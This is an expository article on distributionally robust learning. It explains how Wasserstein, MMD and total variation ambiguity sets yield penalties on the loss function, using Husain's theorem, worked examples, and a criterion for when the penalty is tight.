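# How Wasserstein, MMD and total variation ambiguity sets turn distributionally robust learning into penalties on the learned function

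## What is distributionally robust learning, and how are the sets of distributions drawn?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It considers a set of plausible distributions and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the approach is commonly credited to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of a model, and the distribution is uncertain because the sample is finite or because the model may later be used under different conditions. Much of the interest among machine learning researchers comes from DRO's link to regularization,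 which adds a term to the training loss that penalizes rough or extreme models. For a large family of sets, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the loss function.

### From the average loss to the worst case

Ordinary training starts from a sample of n data points z₁, …, zₙ. In supervised learning a data point is a pair z = (x, y), an input and its correct label. A model f turns x into a prediction f(x), and a loss ℓ scores that prediction against y. Fix the model, and the loss becomes a function of the data point alone:

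h(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y).

For example, with squared error and the model f(x) = 2x, h(x, y) = (2x − y)², which equals 0 at (1, 2) and 1 at (1, 3). The function h depends on the model, and we train by searching for the model whose h has the smallest average over the sample. That average is E_P[h], the expected value of h under the empirical distribution P, which puts mass 1/n on each of the n sample points.

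DRO replaces the average by a maximum over distributions:

minimize over f: sup { E_Q[h] : Q in U }.

The set U is the ambiguity set, and P, the distribution at its centre, is the reference distribution. The problem is usually pictured as a game in which the learner chooses f and then an imaginary adversary, knowing f, chooses Q. The adversary controls only how often each pair (x, y) turns up and cannot change the model or the loss, so h stays fixed. Suppose a model has losses 0, 0, 1 and 3 on a sample of four, so its training loss is 1. An adversary who may shift a quarter of the mass from a zero-loss point to the worst sample point raises the expected loss to 1.75. If a point outside the sample has loss 7 and U allows mass to go there, shifting the same quarter to that point raises the expected loss to 2.75. A pair with a wrong label is also a point of the data space, so the adversary can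 change labels as well as inputs unless U rules that out.

DRO combines elements of two older formulations, taking the expected value from stochastic programming and the worst case from robust optimization. Stochastic programming, which includes ordinary training, assumes that P is correct, and overfitting is one result. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and optimizes for the worst outcome in a set, which Kuhn and colleagues consider too conservative for many applications.

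Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, state as a principle the guarantee that makes this approach attractive for learning. If U contains the distribution that generated the data with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the model's expected loss on new data. The set therefore has to be large enough to contain that distribution, but if it is larger than necessary, the learner also defends against distributions that will not occur. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, call the choice of the set the central design question of the field.

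### Sets that only reweight the sample

Early ambiguity sets followed Scarf and contained every distribution with certain moments, typically a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share those moments, so such a set stays large no matter how much data is collected. Later work mostly uses a ball, which contains all distributions within a distance ε of P. The radius ε can shrink as the sample grows, and at ε = 0 the ball contains only P, so DRO is ordinary training.

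One family of distances for the purpose is the f-divergences. (Many authors write φ-divergence, and φ avoids a clash with the model f.) For distributions on a finite set of points, an f-divergence is the sum over points of

P(z) · φ( Q(z) / P(z) ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Taking φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the sample of four above, taking all the mass off one point and doubling the mass of another costs a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. Now let Q put one per cent of its mass on a fifth point, where P has none. The ratio Q/P has a zero in the denominator, and both divergences are infinite. A chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample, of any finite radius, thus contains only reweightings of that sample. Most data come from distributions spread continuously over the input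 space, and these lie outside every such ball. Staib and Jegelka conclude that the guarantee just described is out of reach for f-divergence balls.

They state the restriction for f-divergences in general, which is slightly too strong. Under the wider definition that Kuhn and colleagues use, mass outside the sample makes the divergence infinite only when φ grows faster than linearly. Reversing the arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence lets Q put mass on new points, but it also makes the divergence infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to some sample point. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to every single point, so the set still excludes the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. For any φ, an f-divergence depends only on ratios of probabilities and ignores how far apart the points are, and it always takes its largest possible value between two distributions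 that have no mass in common.

f-divergence balls are still useful. When the data can take only finitely many values, as early work on these balls assumed, a large enough sample includes all of them and the problem disappears. Chi-squared balls are also convenient, since the worst distribution takes only on the order of n log n steps to compute and the resulting problem is roughly training with a penalty on the variance of the loss. A ball that contains the true distribution guarantees a bound on new data, but other arguments can sometimes establish a bound without that condition. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Henry Lam that balls in the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a radius shrinking like 1/n, give asymptotically the tightest confidence bounds on an expected loss.

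### Distances built from test functions

An integral probability metric (IPM) compares two distributions through the expected values they give to a class F of test functions:

D(Q, P) = sup { E_Q[g] − E_P[g] : g in F }.

If F contained only g(x) = x and its negative, D would be the gap between the two means. A richer class can detect other differences. The test function with the largest gap, if one exists, is called the critic. Adding a constant to g changes both expectations equally, so the gap stays the same. When F contains −g along with every g, D is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. D can still be zero for two different distributions, such as two with the same mean in the example above. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) states that D is a metric exactly when F separates distributions, meaning that any two different distributions disagree on the expectation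 of some function in F.

The class F also affects the size of the ball. Adding test functions puts more constraints on Q, so the ball is smaller at the same radius. Useful classes lie between two extremes described by Husain (2020) in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*. If F contains every bounded function, the ball shrinks to P alone, whatever the radius, whereas if F contains only constants, all distances are zero and the ball contains every distribution.

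For the **1-Wasserstein distance**, F is the set of functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, meaning that their values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. We can also think of P and Q as two piles of sand. The distance is then the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. Moving all the sand by 0.5 takes the same work as moving a tenth of it by 5.

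By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the two descriptions agree, so the lowest transport cost equals the largest value of E_Q[g] − E_P[g] over functions g with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The easy half of the proof shows that this difference cannot exceed the cost of any transport plan, because a grain that travels a distance d changes its value of g by at most d. The harder half shows that the largest difference reaches the lowest cost. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with a haulage contractor who buys sand at each origin and sells it at each destination, at prices that must never make the owner better off carting the sand without the contractor. The contractor's largest profit equals the lowest transport cost. When the cost of moving a grain is the distance it travels, the contractor can use a single price list for buying and selling, and this list is a function g of the kind above because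 prices at two places can differ by no more than the distance between them.

The p-Wasserstein distance adds up the p-th power of the distance each unit of mass travels, then takes the p-th root of the total. For p above 1 its dual form needs two linked functions, and both *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) and *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) obtain the one-function form only at p = 1. An example shows that no choice of F gives an IPM equal to the p-Wasserstein distance when p is above 1. Let P put all its mass at 0, and let Q move one per cent of it to 1. Because expectations are linear in the distribution, the IPM distance from P to Q is one per cent of the distance when all the mass moves to 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance has this property, since it is 0.01 when one per cent of the mass moves and 1 when all of it does. The 2-Wasserstein distance does not,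 since the corresponding values are √0.01 = 0.1 and 1. Wasserstein distances of order above 1 are therefore not IPMs, and results about IPM balls do not automatically apply to them.

A Wasserstein ball also depends on how one measures distance between data points, including their labels. For instance, if changing a label counts as moving a point very far, the adversary can change little besides the inputs. Staib and Jegelka criticize most work up to 2019 for using Euclidean distance or a slight variant, which may suit images poorly.

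**Maximum mean discrepancy** compares distributions through kernel averages. It needs a space of functions built from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which on the real line with width 1 is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It equals 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 at distance 1, and practically zero at distance 10. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k consists of weighted sums of bumps k(x, ·), each placed at some point x, and the limits of those sums. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) sets out the theory, including the theorem that each positive definite kernel has exactly one such space. The inner product satisfies ⟨k(x, ·), k(x′, ·)⟩ = k(x, x′). This implies the reproducing property, which says that the inner product of any function g in the space with the bump at x is the value g(x).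 The norm defined by this inner product acts as a measure of roughness. With the Gaussian kernel of width 1, the smallest norm of any function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 is about 2.25. For the same fall over a distance of 0.1, it is about 20.

Averaging the bumps over a distribution gives its mean embedding, μ_P = E_P[k(x, ·)]. For a sample this is n bumps, one on each data point, each with weight 1/n. The reproducing property then turns expectations into inner products, E_P[g] = ⟨g, μ_P⟩ for every g in the space. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the IPM whose test functions have RKHS norm at most 1, so it equals the largest inner product of such a g with μ_Q − μ_P. That largest value is simply the length of the difference:

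MMD(Q, P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖.

The critic is the difference, scaled to norm 1. Squaring the formula gives the average similarity within Q, plus the average similarity within P, minus twice the average similarity between a point of Q and a point of P. One can compute all three averages from samples. The kernel determines how much the distance detects. With k(x, x′) = xx′, the test functions are straight lines through the origin, so the MMD reduces to the gap between the means. For supervised data, the kernel has to compare pairs (x, y).

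For the third distance, total variation, F contains every measurable function with absolute value at most 1, with no smoothness condition. The gap is largest for the function that equals 1 wherever Q has more mass than P and −1 wherever it has less. If a quarter of the total mass moves from one point to another, the gap is 1/4 at each point, or 1/2 in total, which is twice the share of mass that moved. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, use this doubled scale, and so does Husain. Kuhn and colleagues instead take test functions between −1/2 and 1/2, which makes the distance equal to the share itself, between 0 and 1. Here the radius r is always on this second scale. A ball of radius 0.2 on the doubled scale therefore has r = 0.1, and it lets the adversary reassign up to a tenth of the mass.

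Total variation is also the f-divergence with φ(s) = |s − 1|/2, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that it is the only non-trivial distance that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. Because φ grows only linearly, the adversary can move probability mass to points outside the sample. But total variation ignores how far apart points are, so the distance between a continuous distribution and a finite sample is always 1, the maximum. If the true distribution is continuous, a total variation ball around the sample therefore contains it only when the ball contains every distribution. Wasserstein and MMD balls can contain a continuous true distribution at a moderate radius.

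The differences show up clearly when P is a single sample point and Q is that point shifted along a line.

| Size of the shift | 1-Wasserstein | MMD (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 1 |

For small shifts, the MMD with this kernel behaves like the Wasserstein distance. For large ones it levels off at √2, because two bumps that no longer overlap cannot become any less similar. With a radius of 0.5, a 1-Wasserstein adversary can move all the mass by 0.5, but only a twentieth of it by 10. A total variation adversary can move half the mass any distance, but cannot move all of it, however small the shift. An MMD adversary can move all the mass by about 0.5, or roughly 35 per cent of it any distance. Sensor noise on every input is more like a small shift of all the mass, while a batch of corrupted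 records is more like a large shift of part of it. Kuhn and colleagues connect total variation balls with Peter Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source.

All three test classes are defined from the data space or a kernel, independently of the loss. Fang and colleagues build the class from the losses themselves. Their ball contains every distribution that satisfies a second-moment bound and under which the expected loss of each model under consideration exceeds its sample average by at most ε. Each model's worst-case loss therefore exceeds its training loss by at most ε. With the classical test classes, the excess depends on the model h, and for the same radius it can be larger when the model's loss is rougher or ranges more widely.

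## How does a set of distributions turn into a penalty on a function?

For an IPM ball, a limit on what the adversary can gain follows almost directly from the definition of the distance. Suppose that the loss function h happens to be one of the test functions. Then E_Q[h] − E_P[h] is one of the gaps whose supremum is D(Q, P), so it cannot exceed D(Q, P), which is at most ε inside the ball. If h is three times a test function, the gap is at most 3ε. In general, let Θ(h) be the smallest factor by which we must stretch the test class for it to contain h. Then

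E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ Θ(h) · D(Q, P),

and therefore

worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + ε Θ(h).

For example, if a model has a training loss of 0.4 and its h has a Lipschitz constant of 3, its worst-case risk over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 is at most 0.7. We can compute this bound from the average loss on the sample and the Lipschitz constant of h, without searching over distributions.

Husain's 2020 paper, which treats all IPMs together, measures the stretch against the closed convex hull of the test class. The hull also contains weighted averages of test functions and the uniform limits of those averages. The bound still holds for this larger class because the gap for an average of test functions is the average of their gaps, which cannot exceed the largest one. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) restates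 the general fact, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Alfred Müller, that adding averages, uniform limits and shifted copies of the test functions leaves the distance unchanged. The hull matters most when the class is small. Total variation, for instance, can also be defined using only test functions that equal 1 on some set and 0 elsewhere. A loss with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 is not a multiple of any such function, but it is the average of two of them, so its Θ is at most 1.

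Since constants cancel in the gap, we may subtract from h whichever constant b gives the smallest penalty:

worst-case risk ≤ E_P[h] + ε · inf over b of Θ(h − b).

This is Husain's Corollary 1. The shift doesn't change a Lipschitz constant, but it can greatly reduce the total variation penalty. On the doubled scale, Θ(h) is the largest absolute value of h. If a loss ranges from 10 to 12, that value is 12, and subtracting 11 reduces it to 1. With a radius of 0.2, which lets the adversary move a tenth of the mass, the penalty drops from 2.4 to 0.2. The most an adversary could gain by moving a tenth of the mass from loss 10 to loss 12 is also 0.2. From here on, Θ(h) means the value after the best shift unless otherwise noted.

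### Husain's exact penalty

Even with the best constant, the bound can be far too high. For example, suppose h(t) = sin 2t on the real line, P is a normal distribution centred at 0, and the ambiguity set is the 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around P. The training loss is 0 and the steepest slope is 2, so the bound is 2, although h never exceeds 1. Husain's main theorem replaces εΘ(h) with a penalty that equals the adversary's gain.

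The proof begins by turning the limit on the distance into a price. Husain (2020), in *Supplementary Material for Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization*, writes the worst-case risk as

sup over Q of inf over λ ≥ 0 of { E_Q[h] + λ (ε − D(Q, P)) },

where Q may now be any distribution. For a Q inside the ball, ε − D(Q, P) is not negative, so the lowest value comes from λ = 0 and equals E_Q[h]. For a Q outside, a large λ pushes the value down without limit, so the adversary never benefits from leaving the ball.

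Husain then swaps the supremum and the infimum. The adversary now chooses Q knowing λ, so in general the value could rise. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan shows that it does not, because the expression is concave in Q and linear in λ, and the set of all distributions is compact in the sense the theorem requires.

With λ fixed, the adversary maximizes E_Q[h] − λ D(Q, P). We can read this maximum as a convex conjugate. The conjugate of a function G of Q is a function of h, namely the largest value of E_Q[h] − G(Q), where Q may be any signed measure. Here G is λ D(Q, P) plus a restriction term, which is 0 if Q is a probability distribution and infinite otherwise. The two conjugates are simple:

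- For the restriction term, the conjugate is sup h, because an adversary with no other limit puts all the mass where h is highest.
- For λ D(Q, P), the conjugate is E_P[h] if the hull stretched by λ contains h, and infinity if it does not.

By a standard rule of convex analysis, the conjugate of a sum is the infimal convolution of the conjugates. To compute it, we split h into h₁ + h₂ in every possible way, apply one conjugate to each piece, and take the lowest total. The result is the lowest value of sup h₁ + E_P[h₂] over all splits in which h₂ lies in the stretched hull.

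It remains to add λε and minimize over λ. The smallest λ that admits h₂ is Θ(h₂) by definition, so the total becomes sup h₁ + E_P[h₂] + ε Θ(h₂). Subtracting E_P[h] = E_P[h₁] + E_P[h₂] from the total shows how much the adversary adds to the training loss:

worst-case risk = E_P[h] + inf { sup h₁ − E_P[h₁] + ε Θ(h₂) : h₁ + h₂ = h }.

The term sup h₁ − E_P[h₁] is what an unlimited adversary would gain on h₁, and ε Θ(h₂) is the simple bound applied to h₂ alone. Setting h₂ = h recovers that bound, while setting h₁ = h makes the right-hand side sup h. For sin 2t, sup h is 1, half the Lipschitz bound. The adversary can reach 1 because moving every point to the nearest peak of the sine takes an average distance of π/4 ≈ 0.79, which is within the budget of 1.

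Splits that divide h between the two pieces can do better than either extreme. Husain describes how much better: the exact penalty is the largest subadditive function that lies below both ε Θ(h) and sup h − E_P[h]. (A function is subadditive if its value at a sum is never more than the sum of its values.)

The theorem assumes that h is bounded and that the data space is compact, which for a subset of Euclidean space means closed and bounded. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the set of all distributions on a closed subset of Euclidean space is weakly compact exactly when the subset is compact. On an unbounded space, the mass in a sequence of distributions can move off to infinity, so that the sequence has no limit. The simple bound requires only finite expectations.

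### The cheapest function above the loss

Husain's formula is easier to picture in another form. Take any split of h, and let g = h₂ + sup h₁. Since h₁ never exceeds its supremum, g lies on or above h everywhere. Its average under P is E_P[h₂] + sup h₁, and because constants are free, its penalty is no more than Θ(h₂). In the other direction, any g above h gives a split with h₂ = g and h₁ = h − g, and h₁ is never positive, so this split costs no more than g does. Hence

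worst-case risk = inf { E_P[g] + ε Θ(g) : g ≥ h everywhere }.

We look for a function g that is nowhere lower than the loss h and minimizes E_P[g] + ε Θ(g), the sum of its average and penalty. Every such g gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, because E_Q[h] ≤ E_Q[g] ≤ E_P[g] + ε Θ(g) for every Q in the ambiguity set. We need the minimax argument only to show that the best of these bounds equals the worst-case expected loss. Choosing g = h recovers the simple bound, which is tight when no other g gives a smaller one.

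The form gives the expected answers for the two extreme test classes. When every bounded function is a test function, Θ is always zero and the worst-case risk is the training loss. When only constants are test functions, g has to be constant, and the smallest constant that bounds h from above is sup h, so the worst-case risk is sup h.

Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reached this form independently of the infimal convolution. Their main theorem concerns ambiguity sets described through an RKHS, and a corollary extends it to balls in any IPM. For MMD, the form has a practical advantage over Staib and Jegelka's earlier bound because it only requires g to belong to the RKHS, while their bound uses the RKHS norm of h itself, which is infinite for many losses. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) applies the theorem to sets built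 by robust Bayesian methods and highlights this difference.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a worst distribution Q has mass only where a best function g equals h. This follows because E_Q[h] = E_Q[g] and g is never below h. In an experiment with five sample points, they plotted a smooth g that lay above the loss and touched it at the points the adversary had chosen.

### A worked example

Husain illustrates the gain over the Lipschitz penalty with h(t) = sin 2t + t, a centred normal P and a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 1. The slope of h is 2 cos 2t + 1, which has a maximum of 3, and the average of h under P is 0 by symmetry, so the Lipschitz bound is 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.

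Now let g(t) = t + 1. It lies above h because sin 2t never exceeds 1. Its average is 1 and its slope is 1, so the bound is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. In Husain's notation, this is the split h₁ = sin 2t, h₂ = t. The sin 2t term makes h steep but adds at most 1 to the loss, so replacing it with the constant 1 gives a smaller bound than including its slope.

The value 2 is only an upper bound, since another g might give a smaller one. Whether one does depends on the width of P. The line t + 1 touches h at the peaks of the sine, so the loss at a peak is 1 + t. An adversary who moves every point rightwards to a peak, at an average distance of 1, achieves an average loss of 2. If the standard deviation of P is below about 0.5, the next peak on the right is less than 1 away on average, and the adversary can raise the average distance to 1 by sending some mass to peaks further right. The worst-case risk is then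 exactly 2. For a wide normal, the next peak is more than 1 away on average, and a slightly steeper g that dips towards h between the peaks gives a smaller bound than t + 1. In the limit of a very wide P, the smallest bound is about 1.96.

The example lies outside Husain's theorem because the real line is not compact and h is unbounded, so sup h is infinite. The bound of 2 still holds because it requires only the elementary inequality for a function g above h.

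### Two conditions that are easy to overlook

The function g has to be at least as large as h on the whole data space. Zhu and colleagues give an example where checking only the sample fails. The sample is the single point 0, and the loss is max(|x| − 1, 0), which is 0 there. If the condition is checked only at 0, then g = 0 satisfies it and the computed risk is 0. But their MMD ball, which has radius about 1.12 for a Gaussian kernel of width √2, also contains the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2, whose expected loss is 0.5.

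The other condition concerns jumps in the loss. Husain's theorem allows any bounded measurable h, but the proof uses finitely additive measures, a wider class than ordinary probability distributions. The equality can fail for ordinary distributions. Suppose the data space is an interval and the test functions are all continuous functions between −1 and 1, which again give total variation on the doubled scale. The sample is a single point with loss 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. With radius 0.2, the adversary can move a tenth of the mass, so the worst-case risk is 0.1. But a continuous g that is at least 1 at every other point is also at least 1 at the sample point, so the formula gives 1.

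Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points. Every continuous loss satisfies this. If the assumption fails, the formula can overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

### Penalties for six distances

For the common distances, Θ is easy to find because each test class consists of all functions whose size, by some measure, is at most 1. Husain proves that if the measure is convex and doubles when the function doubles, then Θ(h) is the size of h. If the measure instead quadruples when the function doubles, as a mean square does, Θ(h) is the square root of the size of h. The table gives Θ before and after the best constant shift. Total variation is on the doubled scale, and μ is a fixed distribution that weights the regions of the data space.

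| Distance | Size of a test function, at most 1 | Θ(h) without a shift | Θ(h) with the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein | Lipschitz constant | Lipschitz constant of h | the same |
| MMD | RKHS norm | RKHS norm of h | smallest RKHS norm of h − b |
| Total variation | largest absolute value | largest absolute value of h | half the range of h |
| Dudley | largest absolute value plus Lipschitz constant | the same sum for h | half the range plus the Lipschitz constant |
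| Fisher | mean square under μ | root mean square of h | standard deviation of h under μ |
| Sobolev | mean squared gradient under μ | root-mean-square gradient of h | the same |

The **Dudley metric** limits the sum of a test function's height and slope, so its test class is smaller than either the Wasserstein or the total variation class. Moving a point mass by a distance d gives a Dudley distance of 2d/(2 + d), which is about 0.67 for a shift of 1 and 1.67 for a shift of 10, and never reaches 2. Small shifts therefore count about as much as they do under the Wasserstein distance, while very long shifts count little more than moderately long ones. The resulting penalty depends on both the range and the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Chen and colleagues list a close relative, the bounded Lipschitz metric, which limits the larger of height and slope instead of their sum. The two metrics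 differ by at most a factor of 2.

The **Fisher distance** comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and another, the critic or discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. *Fisher GAN* (2017) introduced a limit on the critic's second moment, which stabilizes training with less computation than a penalty on the critic's gradients. In the original version, μ is the equal mixture of the two distributions being compared. The test class therefore changes with Q, but the theorem on balls needs a fixed one. *Sobolev GAN* (Mroueh, Li and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the distance to other choices of μ and shows that the squared distance is the chi-squared divergence when μ = P.

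This choice connects the penalty to the chi-squared balls used in earlier DRO work. The earlier sample, with losses 0, 0, 1 and 3, has mean 1 and standard deviation about 1.22. A chi-squared divergence of 0.5 corresponds to a Fisher radius of √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so the worst-case risk is at most 1 + 0.71 × 1.22 ≈ 1.87. Taking all the mass off one zero-loss point and doubling the weight of the worst point uses the whole radius but gives a risk of only 1.75. Changing each weight in proportion to its loss minus the mean gives weights of 0.106, 0.106, 0.25 and 0.539 and a risk of 1.87, so the standard deviation penalty is tight here.

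The **Sobolev distance** limits the average steepness of a test function, while the Wasserstein distance limits its steepness everywhere. Husain notes that the resulting penalty resembles manifold regularization, which favours functions that vary slowly where data are dense. An average gradient is also much easier to estimate than a Lipschitz constant. Mroueh and colleagues require the test functions to vanish at the boundary of the data space, a condition that Husain's table omits. Under this condition, the penalty would be finite only for losses that are constant on the boundary.

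The smallest-function-above form also reveals a more serious problem, which is that the ball contains only P, whatever its radius, when P is a finite sample in two or more dimensions and μ has a bounded density. Let g equal the highest value of h everywhere except in narrow dips at the sample points, where it falls to h. E_P[g] is then the training loss, and the dips can be shaped to make the mean squared gradient of g, and so the penalty, as small as we like. The worst-case risk therefore equals the training loss. Measuring the gradient only at the sample points does not help, since g can be flat there. The Sobolev penalty is still a valid upper bound on the adversary's gain, but that gain is zero here. Mroueh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the distributions they compare have smooth, positive densities.

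In the targeted sets of Fang and colleagues, each model's loss is a test function, so the simple bound adds the same ε to every model's training loss. Minimizing that bound would therefore select the same model as ordinary training, and any regularizing effect must come from differences in the exact worst-case risk.

### How reviewers received the theorem

Husain's paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which published the four reviews. The reviewers mostly accepted the mathematics and liked that the paper treated together distances that researchers had usually studied separately. One called this unified view the paper's greatest strength but still leaned slightly towards rejection. The same reviewer noted that all the concrete examples had the simple form in the table, so the full generality might be unnecessary, and asked for a plot or an experiment comparing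 the new bounds with the old ones. Another was frustrated that the paper had no experiment, even on a small dataset. A third asked what practitioners could do with the results and rated the paper marginally below the acceptance threshold.

Much of the criticism concerned a further theorem about GANs. It shows that when the real data may shift within an IPM ball, the worst-case value of a GAN's training objective is at most the ordinary objective plus ε times the largest Θ among the discriminators. Husain takes this as an argument for regularized discriminators. Several reviewers could not see the use of this kind of robustness.

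In reply, Husain pointed to certification as an immediate use, and the published paper includes it. Let h now be the score of a binary classifier, positive for one class and negative for the other. If E_P[h] − ε Θ(−h) is at least 0, the average score stays non-negative for every distribution in the ball. For example, a classifier with an average score of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 2 is certified for 1-Wasserstein shifts up to a radius of 0.4. The certificate covers only the average score, so individual inputs may still receive the wrong sign. The published paper has no experiments.

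The meta-reviewer of Husain's paper recommended acceptance, calling the DRO results a solid improvement to the literature and the GAN results more tentative. The meta-reviewer said the reply clarified the connection to adversarial robustness, but found some special cases not very surprising. In the Wasserstein case, for example, the result amounts to bounding ordinary adversarial robustness by the Lipschitz constant.

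Many RKHSs contain no constant functions apart from zero. This is true of the Gaussian kernel's RKHS even on a compact interval, although one reviewer supposed that a compact data space would avoid the problem. If h belongs to this RKHS, then h − b lies outside it for every nonzero constant b and has infinite norm. The free constant b therefore cannot lower the penalty, but it does extend the bound to losses that are an RKHS function plus a constant.

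## When does the penalty equal the worst case?

The simple bound consists of two inequalities. For every distribution Q in the ball,

E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ Θ(h) · D(Q, P) ≤ Θ(h) · ε.

Suppose that Θ(h) is positive and finite and that a worst distribution Q exists. The penalty is tight exactly when both inequalities are equalities for Q. The second is an equality only if D(Q, P) = ε. The first is an equality only if the gap between the expectations of h/Θ(h) under Q and P is D(Q, P). Up to an additive constant, h/Θ(h) belongs to the closed hull of the test class, and D(Q, P) is the largest gap that any function in the hull can have. So h/Θ(h) must be an optimal critic between P and Q.

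The converse also holds. Suppose h equals a constant plus a times an optimal critic between P and some Q at distance exactly ε, where a is positive. The gap of h is then aε. Stretching the hull by a is enough to include h, so Θ(h) ≤ a, while the simple bound gives aε ≤ Θ(h)ε. Hence Θ(h) = a and the penalty is tight. In short, **the penalty is tight exactly when the loss is, up to a positive factor and a constant, the optimal critic between P and some distribution at distance exactly ε.**

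The size of an adversary's shift is the largest change it causes in the expected value of any test function. If the loss itself is the function that changes most, the expected loss rises by the full size of the shift. If another test function changes more, the expected loss rises by less than that.

A worst distribution may not exist on an unbounded space. Let P put all its mass at 0 on the real line, and let h(x) = √(1 + x²), whose slope approaches 1 but never reaches it. In a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the adversary can move a share ε/x of the mass to a point x. This raises the expected loss by 0.41ε for x = 1, 0.90ε for x = 10 and 0.99ε for x = 100. These gains come arbitrarily close to the penalty ε, so the penalty is tight, but no distribution achieves it. On a compact data space, a worst distribution exists if the loss and the test functions are continuous. Kuhn and colleagues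 review the conditions for other ambiguity sets.

The same reasoning applies to the targeted sets of Fang and colleagues, where the test functions are the losses of the models being considered. A model's worst-case excess reaches ε only if some distribution in the set raises its expected loss by ε without raising any other model's by more. Suppose one model's loss is always half of another's. Any distribution that raised the smaller expected loss by ε would raise the larger one by 2ε and so lie outside the set. The worst-case excess of the model with the smaller loss is therefore at most ε/2.

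### An example with two points

Suppose the data space contains only the points 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, and the loss h is higher at 1. Let p = P(1), q = Q(1) and Δ = h(1) − h(0). The 1-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is |q − p|, the Lipschitz constant of h is Δ, and changing the distribution from P to Q raises the expected loss by (q − p)Δ.

The adversary does best by raising q to p + ε, which increases the expected loss by εΔ, exactly the penalty. The two stay equal until q reaches 1, at ε = 1 − p. For any larger radius, the increase stays at (1 − p)Δ while the penalty keeps growing. With p = 0.7, h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 1.2, the training loss is 0.9 and the figures are as follows.

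| Radius ε | Worst-case risk | Training loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The function g(x) = x is an optimal critic between P and any Q with more mass at 1, and h(x) = Δg(x) + h(0). At ε = 0.5, there is still one distribution at distance 0.5 from P, with q = 0.2. But its optimal critic is −x, and h is a negative multiple of −x plus h(0). Moving from P to this distribution would lower the expected loss, which is why the criterion requires a positive factor.

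MMD and total variation give the same result here as the Wasserstein distance, with the radius rescaled. Every function on two points is a multiple of x plus a constant, so any symmetric IPM that distinguishes the points is a fixed multiple of |q − p|.

### Husain's form of the condition

Theorem 2 in Husain's paper expresses tightness through a training problem. The penalty is tight at radius ε if and only if there is a distribution μ for which h minimizes

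E_P[g] − E_μ[g] + ε Θ(g)

over all bounded functions g. This expression is the loss of a regularized critic. It rewards g for high scores on μ and low scores on P, and charges for Θ(g). Husain describes it as binary classification, with data from μ in the positive class and data from P in the negative class, and finds the connection surprising.

It becomes less surprising once we notice that doubling g doubles the critic loss. If any g has a negative critic loss, larger multiples of it push the loss down without limit and no minimizer exists. Otherwise the minimum is 0, and constants achieve it. On the two-point space, only the slope s = g(1) − g(0) matters, and the critic loss is

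ε|s| − (q − p)s, where q = μ(1).

When |q − p| is below ε, the only minimizer is s = 0. When |q − p| is above ε, the loss falls without limit as |s| grows, provided s has the same sign as q − p. When q − p equals ε, every s ≥ 0 gives a loss of 0, and when q − p equals −ε, every s ≤ 0 does. In general, D(μ, P) replaces |q − p|. Minimizers with a positive penalty can exist only if μ lies exactly ε from P, and they are the positive multiples of the optimal critics between P and μ, plus constants. So Theorem 2 is the optimal-critic criterion in another form. It needs no separate assumption that a worst distribution exists, because μ can be a finitely additive measure in the proof, and for bounded h this wider class always contains a worst case.

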